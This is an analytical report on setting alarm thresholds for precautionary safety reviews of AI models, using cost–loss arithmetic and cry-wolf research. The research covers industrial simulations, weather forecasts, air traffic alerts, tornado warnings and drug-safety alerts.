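The calculations so far assume that reviews are infallible. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) uses a fuller cost model for alarms in business processes. The model includes interventions that prevent only part of the loss, and an extra cost when the alarm is false. For example, a bank that wrongly blocks a credit card pays for a new card and may lose the customer.

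Let *e* be the share of the loss that a review prevents on average, and *K* the extra cost of reviewing something harmless. Acting on a real hazard then saves *eL* − *C*, and acting on a false alarm costs *C* + *K*. The developer should act when:

*p* > (*C* + *K*) ÷ (*eL* + *K*)

Suppose the hypothetical developer's reviews catch 80% of the hazards they examine. They also wrongly delay one in ten of the harmless versions, and each delay costs 20, so *K* is 2. If a miss costs 100, the developer should review a version only if its chance of being hazardous is above 3.7%, rather than 1%. The middle threshold still beats the strict one, but not by much. If each wrongful delay cost 40, the cut-off would rise to 6% and the strict threshold would do better.

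Reviews that often fail are worth less, so the threshold should be higher and fewer reviews held. But improving the reviews is usually better than raising the threshold. At the middle threshold, if reviewers caught 90% of hazards instead of 80%, it would save 36 units a year, more than the 23 that all the reviews cost.

A shortage of reviewers also changes the answer. Suppose reviews are infallible again, but the team can carry out only 12 a year. At the middle threshold it gets about 23 alarms. If it reviews 12 of them at random, it misses more than half of all hazards and the total cost is about 226, much higher than the 127 at the strict threshold. If it reviews the 12 with the highest scores, the total cost is about 106. A team that can't keep up should therefore rank its alarms or raise its threshold rather than review alarms in order of arrival.

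The developer should also consider raising the limit. With 12 reviews a year, one more review would cost 1 and prevent an average loss of 4.9, so hiring more reviewers would be better than accepting a threshold that fits the current staff. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues leave staff capacity to future work.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

Some designers avoid quantifying the harm of a miss by deciding how many false alarms people can tolerate, then catching as many hazards as they can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026, preprint) uses it for a system that listens for vehicles hidden around a corner at blind junctions and warns the driver. The system divides the sound into short windows, and its threshold is set so that no more than a chosen share of hazard-free windows triggers an alarm.

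A budget of 1% produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, nearly one a minute, because an hour contains so many windows. Budgets of 2% and 5% produced 107 and 262. These hourly figures are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so the 58 comes from about six alarms. Even so, the results show why a budget should be in units that mean something to the person who gets the alarms, such as alarms per hour or reviews per month.

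Allowing more false alarms led to earlier and more frequent warnings. With a false-alarm budget of 2%, the system detected 88% of hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. At 5%, it detected 93%, with 2.2 seconds of warning. Whether the extra detections justify another 155 false alarms an hour depends on how harmful a missed vehicle is compared with a false alarm.

For the hypothetical developer, a budget of 20 false alarms a year leads to the middle threshold and a budget of four leads to the strict one. But the strict threshold is the best of the three only if a miss is less than about 21 times as bad as a review, so a developer that chooses a budget of four is implicitly assuming this. A fixed budget can also rule out the best threshold when the base rate changes. If the share of hazardous versions rose from 2% to 20% and a miss were 100 times as bad as a review,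 the developer should switch to the lax threshold, but doing so would exceed a budget of 20 false alarms a year.

A developer can set a budget using only harmless cases. This is the main practical advantage of a budget, because the developer won't have a collection of past disasters to use for rare hazards.

### Fitting a threshold to past records

A developer with enough past cases can skip the formulas and look for the threshold that would have cost least. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested this on loan applications at a Dutch bank, Italian traffic fines and Dutch unemployment benefits. They used some of the older cases to train a program that predicts bad outcomes. They chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on a separate group of older cases and tested it on the most recent 20%. Separate groups matter because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose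 it than on new ones.

The fitted threshold cost less than always raising an alarm, never raising one, or raising one whenever a bad outcome was more likely than not. The one exception was a setting for traffic fines, where never raising an alarm cost slightly less. Sometimes the exact threshold hardly mattered. For one group of loans, every threshold between 0 and 0.4 cost the same when a bad outcome cost five times as much as an intervention. More elaborate rules, with different thresholds at different stages of a case, sometimes did worse on new cases because they fit the old ones too closely.

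These results don't transfer easily to rare hazards, because between 12% and 47% of the cases in these records ended badly. The hypothetical developer sees about 20 hazardous versions in five years. If its test caught 18 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 68% to 99%, wide enough to include the hit rates of both the strict and the lax thresholds. It would also see 980 harmless versions in that time, enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within about two percentage points. The developer would also have to review some low-scoring versions to count the misses.

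Past records also go out of date. Xu and Sankar set their threshold using data from four junctions, and it worked almost as well at a fifth, but their sound classifier had already learned from all five. When they retrained it without the fifth junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. With the car moving, the system at its 2% budget detected only 29% of hidden vehicles. A new AI model could differ from its predecessors at least as much as one junction differs from another, so a developer should recheck a fitted threshold whenever its models or tests change substantially.

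### What if nobody knows the probability or the loss?

The cost–loss rule needs two numbers that nobody has for a harm that has never happened. No record shows how often an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, and estimates of the damage could differ by a factor of thousands. Developers' policies don't supply these numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's policy a score of 0% for fully stating its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, because the policy gives no numerical probability for any of its specific risks. *C* ÷ *L* can't be calculated from such a policy.

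One reply is that any threshold implies a judgement about the ratio, even if nobody estimates it. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives a warning without a probability implicitly assumes something about the cost–loss ratios of the people who receive it. That is a good reason to write the assumption down, so that others can challenge it, but writing it down doesn't make the number any more accurate.

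Another reply is that a rough number may be enough. The middle threshold is the best of the three if a miss costs anything from about 21 to 185 reviews, so two managers who disagree by a factor of eight could still agree on the threshold. Medical researchers use a method called *decision-curve analysis* to make this kind of comparison over a whole range of cut-offs. At each cut-off probability *t*, they calculate:

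net benefit = true positives ÷ *N* − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients. Researchers then compare the result with treating everyone and treating no one. *A machine learning approach to predict intravenous immunoglobulin resistance in Kawasaki disease* uses this method to compare models that predict which children will not respond to the standard treatment. One model had the greatest net benefit at every cut-off above about 13%, so doctors with different cut-offs above that level could agree on which model to use.

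This only helps if the probabilities are roughly right. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, points out that badly calibrated probabilities reduce net benefit. If the hypothetical developer's true base rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, and the loss from a miss were 100, the strict threshold would beat the middle one. For an unprecedented harm, it is easy to misestimate the base rate tenfold, and an error in the estimated loss could compound the mistake.

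If the possible loss is enormous, its exact size matters less. Suppose a review costs $1 million and a miss would do $100 billion of damage, at the low end of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a hazard is above one in 100,000. No quick test could show that a powerful new model is below that level, so it makes sense to review every such model, as Google does before a first external release. But the same arithmetic could justify reviewing almost anything, since anyone can imagine a large enough loss. It also doesn't help a company choose which models to review when it can't review them all.

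A more workable answer is to make the difficult estimate once, in advance, and then rely on something measurable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies first define how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that companies should start with a limited number of scenarios, because modeling every possible risk is extremely difficult. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

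The rule therefore can't produce a precise threshold for unprecedented harm, as the objection says. But it can expose inconsistent choices, such as when a company says a miss would be catastrophic but sets a high threshold for review. It also shows which way to move the threshold when reviews become cheaper or the possible harm grows.

### How people value warnings without a formula

People often choose warning systems by intuition. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested how good that intuition is in a laboratory experiment with 207 subjects, mostly students. Each subject started with $25 and faced a known chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. The cost–loss ratio was therefore 0.25.

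Subjects could also buy a hint about the ball from a randomly chosen "gremlin". Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said black and some always said white. The experimenters changed the mix to control how often the hint gave a false alarm or missed a black ball, and asked subjects how much they would pay for it.

On average, subjects offered close to what a risk-neutral person who calculated correctly would have paid for a hint. But they paid too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. When black balls were unlikely, subjects underreacted to the cost of false alarms. Among risk-neutral subjects whose beliefs were fairly accurate, an extra dollar of expected cost from false alarms lowered the price they would pay for a hint by only about 42 cents. When black balls were more likely, subjects underreacted to the cost of misses instead.

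Ugarov and colleagues think many subjects failed to distinguish the two kinds of error and considered only how many gremlins were dishonest. When asked to explain their choices, 70 of 206 subjects mentioned the share or presence of dishonest gremlins. Subjects' decisions about protection also fit this account. If the only dishonest gremlins were those that always said black, a hint of "white" had to be true, yet 28% of subjects still paid for protection after hearing it, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest.

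The stakes were small, and the chance of a black ball ranged from 10% to 50%, far above the base rates of most serious hazards. Still, the error at low probabilities is worrying for anyone who sets triggers for rare harm, because it leads people to choose alarms that sound too often. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that a smoke alarm that never misses may seem a good idea at first, but less so after a year of false alarms. Their experiment measured only what people would pay before they had lived with the alarm.

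## Do repeated false alarms weaken people's responses in experiments?

Repeated false alarms weaken people's responses in most controlled experiments, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Some people ignore almost every alarm, while others only offer slightly less money for protection. The effect depends largely on how many of the alarms are false, whether people can check an alarm before acting on it, and how much other work they have. The cost–loss rule's assumption that reviewers will treat the twentieth false alarm like the first is therefore risky.

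### When people can only obey or ignore an alarm

Experiments on false alarms go back at least to *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which the psychologist Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock. They received three successive warnings before the shock was due and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective behaviour as separate outcomes and looked for conditions in which false alarms would affect them differently. The distinction is useful because someone can grow calmer after a few cancelled threats and still take an easy precaution.

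Later researchers mostly counted how often people acted. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest answered all the alarms or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, reports the same result from 138 students at the University of Central Florida. This is almost certainly the same study, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The dissertation adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly affected response rates.

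Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while a container of finished product went through a quality check about every ten seconds. When a red light marked a container as faulty, students could send it for rework or let it pass, but couldn't inspect it. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one.

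Manzey and colleagues gave every student an alarm that caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. They varied the share of faulty containers so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's exact record, so they knew how reliable it was.

Students answered almost every alarm when 70% or 90% of alarms were true. When only 10% were true, they answered about 16% of alarms in the second half of the experiment. The share of alarms that were true accounted for about half of the variation in response rates after the analysis set other factors aside (partial eta-squared = 0.54).

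Many individual students did not match probabilities, although the average response rates look as if they did. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms and three answered nearly all. The remaining 16 answered some, usually a larger share than the share that were true. In the 50% group, for example, these students answered 66% of alarms. An average response rate of 50% can therefore come from one person who answers every alarm and another who answers none, and a manager would need to handle those two people very differently.

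The two studies found different rates of matching. Manzey and colleagues told their students the alarms' exact precision after a long practice session, which may have helped them see that answering alarms at random gains nothing. Manzey and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Bliss, in which up to 52% of people answered all alarms or none when they could not check them, compared with at most 12% when they could.

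Some people slow down before they stop responding. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. In the hypothetical developer's quick test, 16% of alarms are true, which is below both figures.

### Why matching is worse than a fixed rule

Suppose a person answers a share *r* of alarms and cannot tell true ones from false ones. If *p* is the precision, then:

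share of correct decisions = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)

Someone who matches sets *r* equal to *p*. The table compares this with answering every alarm and answering none:

| Precision | Correct if answering all | Correct if answering none | Correct if matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 84% | 74% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 63% |

Matching never beats the better fixed rule, because it mixes the better rule with the worse one. A person who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will mostly answer false ones and leave three-quarters of the true ones unanswered.

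The table counts both kinds of error equally, as Manzey and colleagues did when they awarded points. Under their rules, a student who ignored every alarm at 10% precision was choosing sensibly. The result is very different when a miss is far worse than an unnecessary response. If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the hypothetical developer's yearly loss is 63 units when it reviews every alarm and 400 when it reviews nothing. If its reviewers matched their response rate to the alarms' precision, they would review about one alarm in six. The yearly loss would then be about 348 units, and the company would keep only about 15% of the benefit of its screen.

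Matching has two possible defences. A person who can partly distinguish true alarms from false ones should answer only some of them, which an observer might mistake for matching. A person who ignores every alarm never learns whether the alarms have improved, so responding occasionally has some value as a test. Neither defence applies well to the plant experiment, where students could not tell true alarms from false ones and already knew what share were true.

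### When people can check before they act

A precautionary review is a way to check an alarm, which the first group of plant students couldn't do. The other experiments by Manzey and colleagues are closer to a reviewer's situation. In the second, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their arithmetic.

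With this option, almost nobody ignored the alarms. Students checked most alarms in every group up to 70% precision, and even at 10% precision no student ignored 90% or more of them. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most at 50% precision, when they were least certain, and less at higher or lower precision. Students did check less at 90% precision, where they often obeyed the alarm without checking, but they kept checking at 10% precision.

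This asymmetry is encouraging for anyone who has to use a low threshold. The experiment penalised ignoring a real fault and reworking a good container equally, and alarms with 10% and 90% precision leave a person equally uncertain. But the students took more trouble to avoid the first error than the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that playing the operator of a chemical plant may have made missing a fault seem worse, or that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an alarm.

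Checking alarms took time away from other work. In the three groups with the lowest precision, students completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. But students made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and only 82% at 70% precision, because they were more tempted to skip the check when alarms were more reliable.

Making each check harder reduced the rate of checking only slightly in the third experiment, in which 60 students needed about 14 seconds per check. Adding more work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to manage a sequence of coolant valves. The 12 students at 10% precision now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50% precision, checking remained the most common response.

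A team's total workload may therefore matter more than the length of each review, at least when reviews take seconds. A precautionary review can take days or weeks, so there would be little difference between a long review and a heavy workload.

### How much advice and forecasts lose their influence

Students in the plant experiments had to make hundreds of quick decisions. Two experiments on weather risk gave people more time to think and found smaller effects.

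LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage winter road salting. Salting cost $1,000 a night in virtual money, and failing to salt before a frost brought a $5,000 penalty, so the cost–loss ratio was 20%. A computer advised salting whenever the chance of frost reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for the 354 students in the analysis, including a control group that received no advice. The dissertation's "false alarm rate" is a false-alarm ratio, so the table uses that term. The table's figures for missed frosts are calculated from the dissertation's other counts.

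| Threshold for advice | Nights with advice to salt, out of 60 | False alarms | Missed frosts | False-alarm ratio | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than they would have without it. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% reduced compliance by roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but raising it to 30% made no significant difference. Some students also saw the probability of frost, which improved compliance more than a higher threshold did. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people disregard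 warnings.

The lower compliance in the 10% group was a mistake, although the advice was overcautious. Students in that group averaged an expected cost of about $1,056 a night, which they could have cut to $962.50 by salting every time the computer advised it. Students in the 40% group were right to depart from the advice. They averaged about $1,020 a night, while always following the advice would have cost $1,137.50, because the computer did not advise salting on many nights when it was worthwhile. A low compliance score can therefore indicate either a cry-wolf effect or good judgement.

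The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms on the students' behaviour, because each change of threshold altered three things at once. Between the 10% and 40% thresholds, the false-alarm ratio fell by only 15 percentage points, while the number of salting recommendations fell by almost three-quarters and missed frosts rose from none to 11. This is realistic, since an organisation that moves a threshold also changes all three.

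Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, separated false alarms from misses more cleanly. They recruited 2,000 UK residents for an online experiment with ten simulated seasons. Participants started each season with 500 points and would lose them all if the season was extreme, unless they bought protection. The points were worth £5 if the computer later chose that season for payment. Each season, participants saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then stated the most they would pay for protection.

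One group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. The exaggerating system might show a 15% risk as 60%. It gave false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, compared with 13% for the accurate system. All three groups received accurate forecasts in the tenth season, so any difference in their offers then came from their earlier experience.

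| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This is a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = −0.20). Participants still offered more when the forecast probability was higher.

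They probably discounted the warnings less than their experience justified. Someone who knew exactly how the exaggerating system worked would have put the average risk after a final-season warning at a little over 40%, compared with about 73% in the accurate group. A risk-neutral person with that knowledge would have offered roughly 150 points less. Nobody could learn this precisely in nine seasons, but the actual reduction was only 25 points.

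### Why false alarms and misses affect different behaviour

False alarms lower precision, the share of alarms that are correct, so they should weaken people's trust in alarms and their compliance with them. Misses should instead weaken reliance on silence, because they lower the share of silences that are correct.

The plant experiments mostly fit this account. In the first one, students left green lights alone as long as at least 86% of them were correct, no matter how many red lights were false. When fewer green lights were correct, some students began to overrule them, and in the group where only 41% were correct, two of the ten students overruled almost all of them. Students who could check were much more sensitive to misses. They checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. Adding a third task reduced that 40% to about 9%, so students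 relied more on green lights when they were busier.

The online experiment supports half of the account. False alarms had no effect on offers when there was no warning, but misses raised offers whether or not a warning appeared. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that people who experienced misses concluded that the system understated every risk, including those it warned about. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, describes research that attributes compliance and reliance to two separate types of trust.

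Manzey and colleagues' review says other experiments have found that false alarms also reduce reliance. They acknowledge that their own design was poorly suited to detecting this effect. They raised precision by making faults more common, which also made more of the silences wrong, so the two always increased together.

The hypothetical developer's reviewers would have many reasons to doubt an alarm but almost none to doubt a silence, since 99.8% of silences are correct. They could easily comply too little with alarms while relying too much on silences.

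### Four explanations for a weaker response

People may respond less because they have learned that alarms carry little information. They may match their responses to the share of alarms that are true. They may also undergo *habituation*, a gradual loss of reaction to any repeated signal, or simply have too much other work. The explanations predict different results when conditions change:

| Explanation | If alarms stay frequent but become accurate | If other work disappears |
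|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Response recovers once people notice | Little change |
| **Matching** | People answer a larger share | Little change |
| **Habituation** | Response stays weak | Little change |
| **Workload** | Response stays weak | Response recovers |

The plant experiments count against habituation as the main cause, at least over half an hour. Faults were more common in the high-precision groups, so those students also saw more alarms. The stated hit and false-alarm rates imply about 73 alarms per 100 containers at 90% precision and about 42 at 10%. The students who saw the most alarms answered nearly all of them, while those who saw the fewest ignored most of theirs, a pattern that learning can explain but repetition alone can't.

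Learning and matching are harder to separate because both depend on precision. The best evidence for telling them apart is how individuals behave. Someone who has learned that an alarm is nearly worthless, and has no reason to fear a miss, should ignore it every time, while someone who matches should still answer a few. Manzey and colleagues found equal numbers of people showing each pattern at 50% precision and below, so neither explanation accounts for everyone's behaviour.

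A heavier workload harms performance even without false alarms, and it also makes their effect worse. The extra valve task brought back the neglect of alarms that checking had almost eliminated. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bliss and Dunn in which busier people showed a stronger cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites earlier research indicating that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low.

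In the online experiment, false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that once people lose trust in a warning, they don't regain it. But participants may have been giving early and late seasons equal weight, which is sensible if a forecast system never changes, because both are equally informative about it. To test whether trust recovers, participants would have to spend several seasons with a system that had visibly improved, and in this experiment they received only one accurate forecast at the end.

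### When hazards are rare, people also miss what they are looking for

A reviewer can take an alarm seriously and still overlook the hazard. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of baggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

Demanding stronger evidence when targets are rare is reasonable for a searcher who wants to be right as often as possible. By the likelihood-ratio formula for setting a threshold, if both errors are equally bad and half of the images contain a target, the searcher should report one whenever the evidence favours it at all. If only one image in 100 contains a target, the searcher should report one only when the evidence favours it by more than 99 to one. But demanding such strong evidence is dangerous when a miss is much worse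 than a false report.

Safety reviews can miss hazards, and reviewers who expect to find nothing may look less hard. The plant experiments could not reveal this problem because a check always gave the right answer. The alarm helps because hazards are more common among the models it flags. Reviewers would therefore be most likely to miss a hazard when they examine a sample of low-scoring models, where hazards are rarest.

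### How far students resemble a review team

None of these experiments asked people to review an AI system or check an AI model's output. Most used students who had never used the alarm before, and almost nothing depended on the participants' choices. Students in the plant experiment could earn at most €22, and people in the online experiment finished in about ten minutes.

Alarms also came much faster in the experiments. Over the main part of the first plant experiment, a student in the 10% group saw about 84 alarms in 26 minutes. The hypothetical developer's reviewers would take more than three and a half years to see as many. With two weeks between alarms, they would have more time to recover but would learn more slowly, and a few memorable cases might influence them more than the alarms' actual precision. Hazards were far more common in the experiments too. At least 5% of containers were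 faulty in every group, and the chance of an extreme season averaged 50%.

Professional reviewers might respond better than the students did. They usually know why a test gives false alarms, may have to justify skipping a case, and understand the harm a miss could cause. The students kept checking alarms that were 90% false even without a larger penalty for misses, which suggests that a sense of responsibility can matter.

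But review teams face pressures that the students didn't. A review can delay a product or cause conflict with a colleague, and several years of fruitless work may be more discouraging than half an hour of it. Team members may also each assume that someone else has looked carefully. The students worked alone, so the experiments can't show whether colleagues correct one another's neglect or copy it.

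## Do false alarms weaken responses in real workplaces and real emergencies?

False alarms sometimes weaken responses, but field studies find a weaker and less consistent cry-wolf effect than experiments do. In one study, air traffic controllers responded to true alerts just as reliably at facilities where false ones were common. Studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. Doctors and security analysts dismiss most of the alerts they get, but many of those alerts are worthless, so dismissing them may be good judgement rather than fatigue.

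An experimenter can decide who gets false alarms, but field researchers usually have to compare places or people that already differ. Those differences can create an apparent cry-wolf effect or hide a real one.

### Air traffic controllers often act before the alarm

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that there may soon be a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took and whether a loss of separation followed.

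Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher false-alarm ratio did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to controllers often having responded before the alert sounded. Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they often already know about the problem when an alert sounds. Because they barely depend on the alerts, false alarms do little harm.

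The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It compared only five facilities, and if those are the unit of comparison, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Busy facilities might have both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. Radar tracks show what an aircraft did, not whether a controller considered an alert carefully and decided to do nothing.

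*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer and Friedman-Berg, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, and that many alerts were very brief. The low response rate alone doesn't show that controllers had stopped listening, because in many cases there may have been nothing left to respond to.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a much worse alarm. A system covering upper airspace in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and three experienced controllers judged 313 of them false, a false-alarm ratio of 99.4%. Most came from a technical fault. The system failed to match radar data with the position reports sent by aircraft, so it treated one aircraft as two.

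Of 26 controllers who answered a survey about these alerts, 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it, and the other seven said they suppressed them because there were so many. That is a smaller share than among the plant students who could not check their alarms, even though the students' alarms were far more accurate. However, the controllers were reporting their own behaviour and had other ways to see a conflict coming. Nearly three-quarters of the controllers said the false alerts increased their workload.

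The system recorded no incidents, but this is weak evidence that the neglect was harmless. Controllers received only two true alerts in 11 months, so they had few chances to miss one. They also had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier.

Organisations can stop responding to alarms too. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic providers to switch off their safety systems completely. A switched-off alarm produces no data on slow responses, so studies of working alarms may overlook the worst failures.

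### Tornado warnings: more deaths, but no clear change in behaviour

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, but the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for factors such as a tornado's intensity and the length of advance warning, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

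Deaths and injuries matter most, and counting them doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But they measure response only indirectly, because the analysis doesn't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also have weaker housing, fewer shelters or tornadoes that are harder to detect, and statistical adjustment can account for these differences only as far as the data measure them.

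Surveys give more direct evidence of people's decisions. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) used telephone interviews with 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning. The interviews covered 17 events over three years and were finished within about a month of each event. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and kept 4,049 responses after removing doubtful ones. Both studies asked people whether they had taken protective action and compared their answers with the official false-alarm ratio for their county.

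The two studies disagree. The last row of the table is calculated from their reported results. The table gives two ranges for Lim and colleagues because they analysed their surveys in pairs.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **People in the analysis** | 804 | 4,049 |
| **Area** | 17 events across the country | 12 southeastern states |
| **Period** | 2008–2010 | 2016 |
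| **Change in the odds of acting when the county's ratio is 10 points higher** | About 18% lower | Between 3% lower and 15% higher; between 6% lower and 13% higher |

Trainor and colleagues' estimate lies well outside both ranges, so a lack of data in the larger study can't explain the disagreement. In a more detailed analysis, they found a stronger effect on taking shelter than on milder steps such as looking for more information. When the ratio was 10 points higher, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

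Both studies have serious weaknesses. Everyone in a county has the same official false-alarm ratio, so Trainor and colleagues in effect compared 17 counties, and any other difference between those counties could have produced their result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part, and women and older people were overrepresented. They themselves urge significant caution about the finding.

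Lim and colleagues studied many more counties, but the false-alarm ratios differed less between them. On average, about 87% of warnings in their respondents' counties had been false, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Comparing high ratios with very high ones can't show how people would respond to a much more accurate system. Respondents also had to remember what they did in past tornadoes, possibly from long ago.

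Neither study found that people had even a rough idea of how many warnings were false, which they should have if they ignore warnings because they have learned that most are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated on average that 39% were false, less than half the true figure, and their guesses barely correlated with their own county's record. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. People in that survey took less action if their county had more false alarms, but their perception of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did.

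People have little opportunity to learn what share of warnings are false. The counties in the larger study averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and the weather service doesn't tell the public afterwards that a warning was false. Residents and forecasters also count false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down at the far end of the warned area, forecasters count the warning as correct, but a family that sheltered for half an hour under a clear sky may remember it as a false alarm.

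Lim and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. So were people who thought alerts were more accurate. This may be because some people follow the weather closely, notice false alarms and take shelter when told to. A survey at a single point in time can't test this explanation, and it doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

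Of the respondents, 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. Many felt relieved and grateful when a warning proved false. When asked why they had not acted in a past tornado, 1,341 people said they didn't believe the storm was a threat, 868 cited an earlier experience and 459 doubted the alert's accuracy. Some of those earlier experiences were probably false alarms, but the survey did not count those separately.

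Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are undecided. Their evidence supports this advice for small changes in the false alarm ratio, which most residents would never notice. It doesn't rule out the casualty effect that Simmons and Sutter found, and it doesn't support a large increase in false alarms.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Many hospitals use software that warns a doctor when a prescription may be dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact. The doctor can change the prescription or *override* the alert, which means going ahead despite it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

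According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from an American government patient-safety site, the vast majority of these alerts have no clinical importance and doctors should ignore most of them. Even a careful doctor would therefore override most alerts, so the high override rates that people often cite as evidence of alert fatigue don't establish it on their own.

Suppose two doctors each get 2,000 alerts, of which 100 are useful. The first judges every alert correctly. The second overrides 95% of them without reading them:

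| | Useless alerts overridden | Useful alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful doctor** | 1,900 of 1,900 | 0 of 100 | 95% |
| **Doctor who does not read them** | 1,805 of 1,900 | 95 of 100 | 95% |

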